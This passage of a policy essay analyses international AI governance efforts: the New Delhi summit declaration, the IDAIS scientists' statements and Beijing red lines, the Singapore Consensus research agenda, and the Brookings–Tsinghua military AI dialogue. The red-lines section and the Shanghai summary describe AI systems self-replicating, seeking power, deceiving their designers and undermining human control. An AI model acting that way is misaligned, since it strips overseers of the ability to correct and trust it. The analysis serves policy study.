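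CCG claims some credit for the language item in the table. According to GNI's summary, the two organisations contributed to two of the summit's expert groups and helped shape the companies' commitment on multilingual AI. This modest claim may be true, but India has many languages and would have wanted such a commitment anyway, and companies that hope to sell to Indians have a commercial reason to make it. Ravindran also mentions that MLCommons, an industry-funded body that maintains tests for AI, was already working on neglected languages. Separating CCG's contribution from these other causes would require the expert groups' records.

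The commitment is also narrower than what CCG's participants wanted. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes joint work on datasets and benchmarks, with "flexibility" in how companies evaluate their models. A company could meet the commitment by testing a model thoroughly in Marathi while underpaying the people who labelled the Marathi data.

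In the other commitment, companies agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems. These are due by the next summit, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. Ravindran values this because governments cannot plan for changes in employment without knowing which jobs people use AI for. The companies will choose what to release, though, so they may leave out the findings that are most awkward for them.

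Neither commitment deals with severe risks. At Seoul, companies had promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those levels. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, called the Delhi commitments "fairly mild" by comparison, but noted that several companies had never published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. Although the Delhi commitments cover less serious risks, they could still be more useful if companies keep them and ignore the Seoul ones.

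### What the host wanted

India wanted the summit to be about using AI rather than restraining it, and it also wanted investment. Fortune reported that the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion in investment in AI and related technology within two years. The conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035 for renewable-powered data centres.

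The declaration's text on resources had to be compatible with those announcements. Singh and colleagues estimate in one of their essays that Indian data centres will use 358 billion litres of water a year by 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025, and most of these centres are in cities already short of water. India has no binding national rules on data centres' water use. The declaration supports energy-efficient AI and refers to another set of voluntary principles, which don't bind investors.

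Ravindran defends this emphasis. He argues that AI offers large and immediate benefits to people who lack basic healthcare and schooling, and that for them the conversation should not start with a tiny chance of extinction. He estimates that over 60% of the summit's events dealt with safety, access, international cooperation or related matters, a very broad category. He also said that he disagreed with many things in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, even though he was India's nominee to its advisory panel.

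Ravindran's point about priorities is reasonable, but it is a better argument for adding subjects than for removing one. Hospitals that depend on AI have more to lose from an unsafe system than hospitals that have never used it. CCG's participants came from many of the countries he had in mind, and they asked for incident databases.

### How the United States could sign

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, spoke against global governance of AI the day before the declaration came out. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes his reason, that AI cannot flourish under "bureaucracies and centralised control". The US government then endorsed the declaration.

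There was no contradiction, because the declaration creates no bureaucracy and controls nothing. Governments only "take note of" most of the new initiatives, and they twice promise to respect national sovereignty or national laws. The declaration also meets most of the requests the Americans reportedly made in Paris, since it does not mention existential risk or the UN and treats the environment mainly as a question of efficiency.

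Singh and colleagues regard the American and British signatures as India's success in balancing different approaches to AI, but the text had moved a long way towards the American position. Britain's signature is harder to explain. Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it was unclear about global governance and too weak on national security, and the Delhi text is hardly clearer about governance or stronger on security.

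Washington also had commercial reasons to make the summit a success. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled Vice-President Vance's effort in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists senior State and Commerce Department officials in his delegation, which offered American technology as the route to "sovereign" AI, systems that a country owns and controls itself. According to Brookings, Kratsios took account of how much other governments wanted such systems. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains.

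### Companies, scholars and the crowd

Critics of the summit thought companies had more influence than anyone else outside government. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Fortune that the official photographs made it look "exclusively about Silicon Valley's Impact in India", though he saw real interest in open-source and local AI away from the cameras. Some policymakers compared the event to a trade fair. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said that people in the corridors spoke very urgently about concerns from child safety to loss of control, but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. Stuart Russell, however, was glad to see any company commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments.

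Companies had one clear advantage over scholars because they could refuse to sign the commitments, which were worth little without their signatures. Ravindran says that the organisers kept the obligations light and that two companies still declined. A law school that disliked the declaration could only publish its objections. CCG and GNI, whose staff wrote the criticism of the "participation paradox", criticised the influence of large technology firms while also relying on corporate money. Google, Amazon and Airbnb sponsored their February convention, alongside foundations and other non-profits.

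Company pressure does not fully explain what was missing. Ravindran's working group included only governments and international organisations, and he says that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all supported the commons when he proposed it. The governments involved had their own reasons to avoid obligations.

The organisers base their defence of the summit on attendance. Perrigo (2026) called it the largest AI summit ever. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000, with delegations from more than 100 countries, and argue that by hosting it, India made the spread of AI to poorer people a legitimate subject for diplomacy in its own right. Carnegie India was hardly a neutral judge, since it had co-hosted AIGI's meeting and advised one of the working groups. *Impact, Development, and Deployment*, published by ORF America, the American arm of another co-host, acknowledges "logistical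 chaos" but says that the energy of thousands of start-ups helped the summit's substance.

An open summit also gives scholars from poorer countries a chance to meet. On the last official day, researchers launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes it as a response to these scholars' under-representation in work on AI safety. Ravindran, who is involved in the network, calls it an unofficial product of the summit. The Indian government approves of the network, but no state sponsors it.

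The declaration was finished before these visitors arrived, so none of them could affect it. A seat in a working group in December gave more influence than a speaking slot in February, and the government decided who got one. In the Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*, CCG and GNI ask future hosts to give outsiders a structured role in drafting and to publish summaries of how their advice affected the result. Switzerland could publish such summaries fairly easily, but they would also reveal how much advice it had ignored.

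## Scientists' joint statements: the International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Singapore Consensus

In New Delhi, scholars contributed proposals to a text that governments controlled. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), scientists from China and the West write a statement themselves and then take it to officials. They can ask for things that no ministry would propose, but no government has agreed to the statement when they finish writing it.

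### Who runs the Dialogues

Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu now at Tsinghua. FAR.AI, a Californian non-profit, organised it with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop the event, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* describes how the forum began as a FAR.AI project and later became independent. Heide is another former member of GovAI, according to China Focus.

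Private foundations pay at least part of the cost. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the Dialogues. The Berggruen Institute, which also funds the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, helped host the 2024 meeting in Venice.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes how participants discuss research and possible rules, then turn the discussion into a short text, published in English and Chinese, which they sign as individuals. They then present it to people with more power, who in Beijing and Shanghai were senior Chinese officials and company executives. In Venice they were policymakers and public figures, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed the statement. No similar session with serving American officials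 appears in the accounts of the first four meetings. This is a serious gap, because Washington has been the main opponent of international rules since 2025.

Tsinghua supplied more signatories to the first four statements than any other university. Others came from Berkeley, Montréal, Toronto, Oxford, Cambridge, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Peking University and Fudan University in Shanghai. Some signatories were not academics. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three of the four statements, and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, signed in Beijing. Two of those who signed in Shanghai worked for a Chinese academy with direct government ties.

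### From a general warning to a list of measures

| Meeting | Date | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | A call for coordinated global action on AI safety |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Five red lines for AI systems |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | A call to treat AI safety as a "global public good" |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | A warning about AI systems that deceive their makers |
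| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Measures against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Ditchley Park meeting took place just before the Bletchley summit, and its organisers hoped it would inform talks between governments. Russell wanted to put the burden of proof on AI developers. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes him as saying that if developers cannot show that their approach is safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems".

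In Venice the participants proposed institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes how developers would have to show their own national authorities that a model would not cross red lines such as those from the Beijing dialogue, and how countries that broke the common standards could lose access to markets. The scientists also asked for research on verification, so that states could check each other's claims. The Shanghai statement called for an international body to coordinate these checks.

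The London meeting, which the Safe AI Forum hosted with AIGI, dealt with a more immediate danger. Its signatories predicted that within a year people with very few resources would acquire some hacking abilities that only states had possessed before, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In the full text, published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they ask governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. A "legal compact" would make these rules binding. The signatories also want compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, so that suppliers do not unknowingly help someone build a pathogen. They say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

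The London text does not use the phrase "red lines". The scientists seem to have moved from declaring what AI must never do to telling governments what to do next, which gives ministries something they could adopt.

### The Beijing red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five limits:

- **Copying or improving itself.** No AI system should do this without a human's explicit approval and help. The limit also covers building a new system that is at least about as capable.
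- **Seeking power.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Helping to make weapons.** No system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties against biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out an attack by itself that causes serious financial loss or similar harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

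To enforce these limits, governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size. Access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that a country's regulations met common standards. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The market rule closely resembles the certification plan that Robert Trager and his colleagues published seven months earlier. Trager signed the Beijing statement, so he may well have brought the idea with him. Several of China's leading computer scientists and a former vice foreign minister supported the plan's central idea in Beijing, but no state did.

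The limits leave a lot of room for interpretation. A regulator would have to decide when an increase in power is undue, how much help with a weapon is substantial and how often a system must deceive people before it does so consistently. The limit on self-improvement has a different gap, because a company that uses its models to build their successors would arguably comply if an engineer approved and assisted each step. In September 2026 three campaigning organisations asked governments to limit this process itself, known as recursive self-improvement, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

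Later Dialogues suggest that AI systems have approached or crossed some of these lines. In Shanghai the signatories said that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. In London they said that some models could carry out offensive operations that had once taken specialists weeks. It is debatable whether either finding amounts to a breach, and nobody has the authority to decide.

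### Singapore's research agenda

In April 2025, Singapore's government hosted a conference whose participants produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Scholars did most of the writing, as in the Dialogues, but they had the less ambitious goal of setting priorities for research instead of limits on AI.

China Focus counts 88 signatories from 11 countries. Singaporean officials, in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, refer to more than 100 experts from 11 countries, presumably because they include everyone who took part. The text builds on the International AI Safety Report and groups technical research into three areas:

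1. **Risk assessment** covers ways to measure how severe and how likely a harm is, including tests and outside audits.
2. **Development** covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify the result.
3. **Control** covers how to monitor a system after its release and intervene if something goes wrong.

A second conference, on 18–19 May 2026, produced a new edition with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because efforts to prevent misuse had not been enough. This area includes reporting incidents and repairing vulnerable software faster. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

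The writers compiled proposals from the Safety Report and similar work, sent the draft to a steering committee and all the participants, and revised it several times. The three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, the social enterprise in Beijing. Singapore provided the venue, and its digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, had a seat on the 14-member steering committee and supplied four of the secretariat's seven members.

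Rival countries can support such a text without giving up much. Casper and Mindermann call some subjects "areas of mutual interest", meaning that competitors lose little by working on them together. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information on aviation safety. A better test for dangerous abilities helps every government, whereas a limit on those abilities disadvantages some more than others. The contributors in 2026 included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and officials from Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the EU. Many Americans contributed, but nobody from the US government did.

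The Singapore Consensus also suits its host. It argues that doubts about safety are slowing the adoption of AI, so safety research helps business as well as the public. Singapore has good reasons to promote that message, because it is a small trading state that wants both American and Chinese companies as partners.

Eight of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee, including Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang, have also signed at least one IDAIS statement. The two sets of texts are therefore not independent opinions, just as the Safety Report and the UN panel's report are not independent of each other.

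### Echoes

Many people have taken up the idea of red lines since the Beijing meeting. Two months after the meeting, Concordia AI cited its five limits at the Seoul summit and urged governments to agree on red lines of their own. AI companies promised at Seoul to define intolerable risks, but each would set its own limits, whereas the Beijing limits were meant to apply to everyone.

In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and ten Nobel Prize winners. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on limits for AI by the end of 2026. The call gives examples, such as bans on bioweapon design and mass surveillance, but leaves the choice of limits to governments, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*.

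That December a roundtable tried to be more precise. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers seven areas, from the manipulation of children to autonomous weapons. The organisers acknowledge that the specific limits had notable support but that not everyone agreed with them.

Officials began to use similar language in the autumn of 2026. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later in September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Both measures resemble what the Shanghai signatories had asked for. In a response from the Future of Life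 Institute, Aguirre welcomed the leaders' call but wanted practical solutions to follow (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

The same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In November, five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

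### Has any government adopted a limit?

Two limits do exist, but neither seems to have come from the Dialogues. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but negotiators reached political agreement on it in December 2023, three months before the Beijing meeting, so the Beijing statement cannot be the source. The other limit is the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, which is the only limit on AI that both the United States and China have accepted. It came after the Beijing meeting, but its subject is not among the five red lines.

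Zhang went further, saying after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the Dialogues' statements as a reference for their policies and regulations, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). He is well placed to know, but he is also one of the founders of the Dialogues and did not name a regulation. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the Beijing statement. This is good evidence that the scientists had access to officials, but the officials may have been enthusiastic without intending to carry out the proposals.

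The London statement more closely matches later government talks. Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that in May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said planned talks with China would aim to keep powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors. A month earlier, the scientists had named the same threat and the same two countries. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two governments discussed an alert system for AI incidents in September. But that spring Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown a large increase in hacking ability, which would have alarmed both governments even without the scientists' statement. Crediting the London meeting would require evidence that either government had seen the statement when it set the agenda.

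The reception of the Singapore Consensus is better documented. According to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025), ministers and officials from 18 countries and international organisations acknowledged it in May 2025 as an important document for future discussions. This is very mild uptake, because the minister who wrote the summary belonged to the government that had hosted the conference, and acknowledging a list of research topics does not commit anyone to funding the research.

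### Easy agreement and shared definitions

One objection is that eminent people can easily agree on general wording that nobody has to act on. Silicon UK reported that the philosopher Toby Ord, who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there, but few people of any nationality would defend an AI system that helps terrorists build a bioweapon. The Venice statement's warning that loss of control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes", quoted by the news site Futurism, is similarly broad. Participants in the Athens roundtable discussed particular limits and did not fully agree on them.

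The selection of participants makes agreement even easier. The founders set up the Dialogues to prevent the worst outcomes from AI, including human extinction, so scientists who thought these fears exaggerated had little reason to attend. In the Pugwash talks on missile defence, by contrast, the Soviet scientists at first rejected the American argument, and some were later persuaded. The Dialogues produced no comparable change of mind in Yao and Zhang, who helped found them and so presumably shared the concern from the start.

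The usual reply is that governments cannot negotiate about things they have not defined. Li, for example, argues in China Focus that shared vocabulary and technical knowledge will be ready when political conditions improve. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary of AI terms is meant to help build that vocabulary. A ban on deceptive AI means little if one country knows how to test for deception and the other does not, and neither would sign a treaty without a way to catch the other cheating.

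This is a good argument for the Singapore agenda, which includes research on hardware that could let a state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing commercial secrets. It is weaker for the Beijing red lines. The 2026 Singapore agenda still lists defining "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control as a task for researchers, so two years after Beijing, several of the same scientists were treating the definitions as unfinished. The Beijing statement gave governments a useful list of subjects to define but did not define them.

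Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. If so, governments could require a good deal of testing now, before scientists agree on every definition.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. If so, scientists have reason to keep writing joint statements, because ministers would then want measures they could adopt within days. A rule against AI systems that "unduly" increase their power is not specific enough to adopt that quickly, unlike a requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

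## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began talks on military AI in October 2019. They published nothing about the talks for the first few years, unlike the scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, who publish a statement after each meeting. The two institutions have now met 14 times, and China Focus calls theirs the most durable channel between American and Chinese experts on AI. It may also have the most impressive result. The two teams of experts agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that principle months later, in November 2024.

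### Founders, funders and participants

The talks grew out of a conference that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. At a public panel, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), CISS deputy director Xiao Qian recalled that after a session on AI, Brookings approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and suggested a dialogue between the two countries. The first round took place in October 2019, when CISS was less than a year old. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) names Fu and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings, as the founders.

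Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, gave two reasons for them at the panel. People in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race while their governments barely discussed the subject with each other, so each could easily misread what the other was building. He also thought a bilateral forum was a better place to start than a global one, because rules on nuclear weapons had begun between the superpowers and spread from there.

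Two private donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, pay for the dialogue. Minderoo's founder is the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. The teams meet about twice a year in third countries, but met online during the pandemic. Brookings describes the venues as neutral, although at least two rounds took place in Munich, and Germany is an American ally.

The delegations have included nearly 40 experts. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official for part of the Biden administration, became head of the American team after leaving government. His colleagues include Ryan Hass, who worked on China in the Obama White House, and David Edelman, whom Brookings (2026) introduced as a former special assistant to President Obama. CISS draws on more than 20 Chinese specialists from several universities, but not all of them attend every round. One of these specialists, Lu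 Chuanying, also signed the Oxford memo on the AI summits.

Brookings and CISS call the dialogue Track II, but Xiao and Zhu report that the organisers invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. That puts some of the meetings close to Track 1.5, depending on who the observers were and whether they spoke.

### What happens in a round

In the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos before meeting. Meserole thought the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. If American officers believe the Chinese don't know how unreliable the technology is, they will expect China to use it quickly and without safeguards, and may skip safeguards themselves to keep up. Chinese officers could reason the same way about the Americans. A memo in which the other country's experts describe AI failures accurately makes it harder to justify skipping safeguards on these grounds,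 though it can't show whether that country's military listens to its experts.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote short scenarios to move participants away from prepared positions. In a typical one, an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident, but participants are not told which country owns it, so they cannot simply defend their own government. Other scenarios covered disinformation, autonomous weapons in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders. The first set included nuclear weapons. Schneider had wondered whether the group was ready to discuss them and found that it was.

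The teams take turns writing the scenarios, which tend to show what worries the team that wrote them. At in-person meetings, the teams have also played full wargames, with Americans and Chinese on the same side, to see how an AI system's mistake might escalate a conventional war.

Meserole also credited the dinners. The participants had got to know one another before the pandemic, which helped when they could only meet online.

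By early 2024 the teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They made less progress on confidence-building measures, the practical steps that let rivals reassure each other. Xiao said at the panel that the dialogue had achieved its original aims of communication and understanding, but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. Hass said on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that some meetings seemed to produce nothing, while others seemed to produce a sudden advance.

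They also disagreed about where the technology was going. The Americans tended to take artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in every area, more seriously as a near-term prospect. Lu said in January 2025 that he did not expect current methods to achieve it, though Xiao pointed out that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about this among themselves. Schneider thought the group could leave the question open, because the risk of war depends on when leaders come to believe that a system is good enough to make strategic decisions for them, whether or not they are right.

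### One term, two definitions

The participants found early on that they used the same words to mean different things. A working group therefore set out to define the main terms, encouraged by the example of the five official nuclear powers, which had published a nuclear glossary in 2022 after about ten years of difficult discussions. Xiao and Zhu report a consensus on 25 terms. The consensus must have been on which terms to define, because each team wrote its own definitions and many of them differ.

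Brookings published the American version, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), on 30 August 2024. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 more terms about risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms that March and another, apparently "dual-use technology", in January 2026. Some of its definitions are surprisingly exact. For example, it defines a risk as catastrophic if the event would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population, or leave at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable.

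"Meaningful human control" is a good example of how far apart the definitions can be. The American experts give it three components:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge that the action is lawful;
- the designers have tested the weapon, and the operators have the training to control it effectively.

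In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts begin their definition by warning that the term is not an official military one. They take it to mean that a human confirms the weapon's actions at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before a strike.

Suppose a well-trained operator studies an area, decides that an attack there would be lawful, and launches a tested drone that then picks its own target. This could arguably meet the American definition, but it would fail the Chinese one because nobody confirmed the target before the strike.

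That does not make Chinese policy stricter. The same Chinese glossary cites a 2022 government paper that defines unacceptable autonomous weapons. Such a weapon must have at least five features: it is lethal, no human controls it at any stage, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways humans do not expect. A drone that its operator could switch off would therefore fall outside the definition. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban on such weapons would restrict China very little.

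The two glossaries show negotiators that a treaty on "meaningful human control" should define the term. The governments have not yet agreed on a definition. In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, a participant in the dialogue, was still asking them for one, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

### Advice to governments

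Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI in November 2023. Two months later, Brookings published a first set of suggestions, *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* (2024). *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), which Brookings published in April, drew directly on the work with CISS. It recommended that officials discuss how to stop military AI from causing unintended escalation, and dangers that both countries share, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids or the release of engineered pathogens. It also raised deepfakes, since officials need to know whom to call if, for example, a fake video made in one country starts to circulate in the other.

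The governments held their talks in May 2024, and Hass later called the meeting "shambolic". The two delegations expected different agendas. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

Five years of unofficial talks had evidently not prepared the official ones. Even the two institutes had different expectations. In the month that Brookings published its advice, which was to put military AI on the agenda, Xiao and Zhu wrote that they thought the governments would find it easier to start with AI governance in general.

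Members of the two teams have since written more about what to do in a crisis. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. First a system fails or a government uses it provocatively, then the system acts, the action does harm, and the injured country responds, perhaps with AI systems that can also fail. Ideally, governments would deal first with the crises with the highest risk (probability multiplied by seriousness), but nobody can yet estimate the probabilities. Sisson suggests they could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or begin with the systems closest to use.

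Kahl, replying in the same publication, points out that any agreement of this kind would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone with AI software looks the same as one without it, and the same hacking tool can sit on a civilian or a military network. Proper checks would require so much access that each country would fear spying. He therefore prefers measures that need little or no inspection, such as the countries warning each other before exercises with drone swarms and agreeing on how to confirm that a voice on a crisis line is real.

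CISS published a longer report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in August 2026, after Trump and Xi had agreed to resume official talks. Members of the Chinese team wrote all five essays, but a reader could easily take the report for a joint text because its title names both countries and CISS presents it alongside the 14 rounds of dialogue.

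Some of its proposals are practical. Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a hotline for establishing facts before assigning blame. Each country would send the other a short standard message giving the time of an incident, the sector affected, how confident it was about who was responsible, any signs of deception and what it had done to contain the problem. Dong Ting of CISS wants a few hours for consultation before either government responds politically to a suspicious video. Xiao's essay puts more of the responsibility on Washington, which she says needs "a shift in mindset" away from treating China only as a rival.

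Sisson and Jiang wrote a more balanced pair of papers for Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. As AsiaOne reported, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposed banning AI that attacks nuclear command systems by itself and setting up a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

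### Who deserves credit for the nuclear statement?

People connected with the dialogue have made different claims about the 2024 statement. Kahl said only that the principle had emerged as an area of agreement in the talks and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Qi writes that Track II talks in general have had "tangible policy impact". Forrest, the funder, went further, saying the agreement "came from the publication of a common glossary". Jack Shanahan, a retired general, made the strongest claim. He told NPR that the statement was only possible because of years of Track II talks, but he did not single out the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in the words NPR quotes.

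The order of events rules out some of these explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | First round of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue |
| 2022 | The United States, Britain and France promise human control over nuclear use |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi endorse official talks on AI |
| April 2024 | Brookings reveals that the two teams agree on human control of nuclear decisions |
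| May 2024 | An American official publicly asks China and Russia to make the same promise; the US and Chinese governments hold talks on AI |
| August 2024 | The two teams publish their glossaries |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm the principle in Lima |

Forrest's explanation does not fit these dates. The teams had agreed on the principle by April, before they published either glossary, and the six terms they discussed in Munich that February did not include nuclear control. Working on definitions may have helped them understand each other, but the principle did not come from the published glossary.

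The dialogue also cannot explain the American position in 2024. The Biden administration had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of nuclear policy. Kahl held his Pentagon post when the review came out, and he later led the American team in discussing the same principle with Chinese experts. The scholars may well have taken the idea from the government.

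China had not made the promise before, but it had several reasons to make it that did not depend on scholars. It was already telling the UN that acceptable autonomous weapons must always remain under human control. The United States had publicly asked for the promise, and diplomats could discuss it privately before the leaders met in Lima.

The promise also required little of either country. It involves no inspections, and presumably no leader wants to hand this decision to a machine. It doesn't restrict the use of AI to detect an attack, choose targets or advise a president. Qi likewise writes that AI's strategic role goes beyond "controlling the button", because militaries build it into many parts of a larger system. His colleague Sun Chenghao considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute,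 whom AsiaOne cites, welcomed the agreement but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, suggests that cooperation may be easier on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than elsewhere in either field.

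But if China gave up so little by making the promise, it is odd that it did so two years after the three Western nuclear powers. Perhaps Beijing disliked adopting a rule that Washington had written, or was saving its agreement for a summit. It may also have worried about what else "human control" would commit it to. Unofficial talks could have eased that last worry, because Chinese experts had worked through nuclear scenarios with former American officials and CISS was sending reports to its government. The dialogue reached the third step of influence if one of those reports persuaded an official that the promise was safe, but nobody has published such a report.

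The military talks that China cut off after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 are a clearer example of how Track II can help a government. Sarah Beran recalled that American officials first tried out their ideas for restoring the talks in unofficial dialogues. If the Chinese participants had reacted badly, the White House could have dropped an idea without having officially proposed it. Edelman, who has worked on both sides of this arrangement, calls the government's position "total deniability".

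The nuclear principle could have taken a similar route, with the scholars passing it from American policy to Beijing through the unofficial talks. Shanahan would then be right that the talks mattered, although the scholars would not have supplied the idea. This route would also explain why a former Pentagon official was a good person to lead the American team.

The public record establishes that the experts discussed nuclear decisions, that they had agreed on the principle at least seven months before the presidents endorsed it, and that their institutes reported to officials. This is good evidence of access, but it does not show when Beijing decided to accept the principle or on whose advice. CISS's reports to the Chinese government and the Chinese briefing papers for Lima might show this. If Chinese leaders had approved the principle before the experts took it up, the dialogue could not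 have changed their minds. For now, it is plausible that the talks made agreement easier. Supporting Shanahan's "only possible" claim would require showing that the official channels could not have reached agreement alone, and the public evidence falls well short of that.

### Does the dialogue mainly help Beijing?

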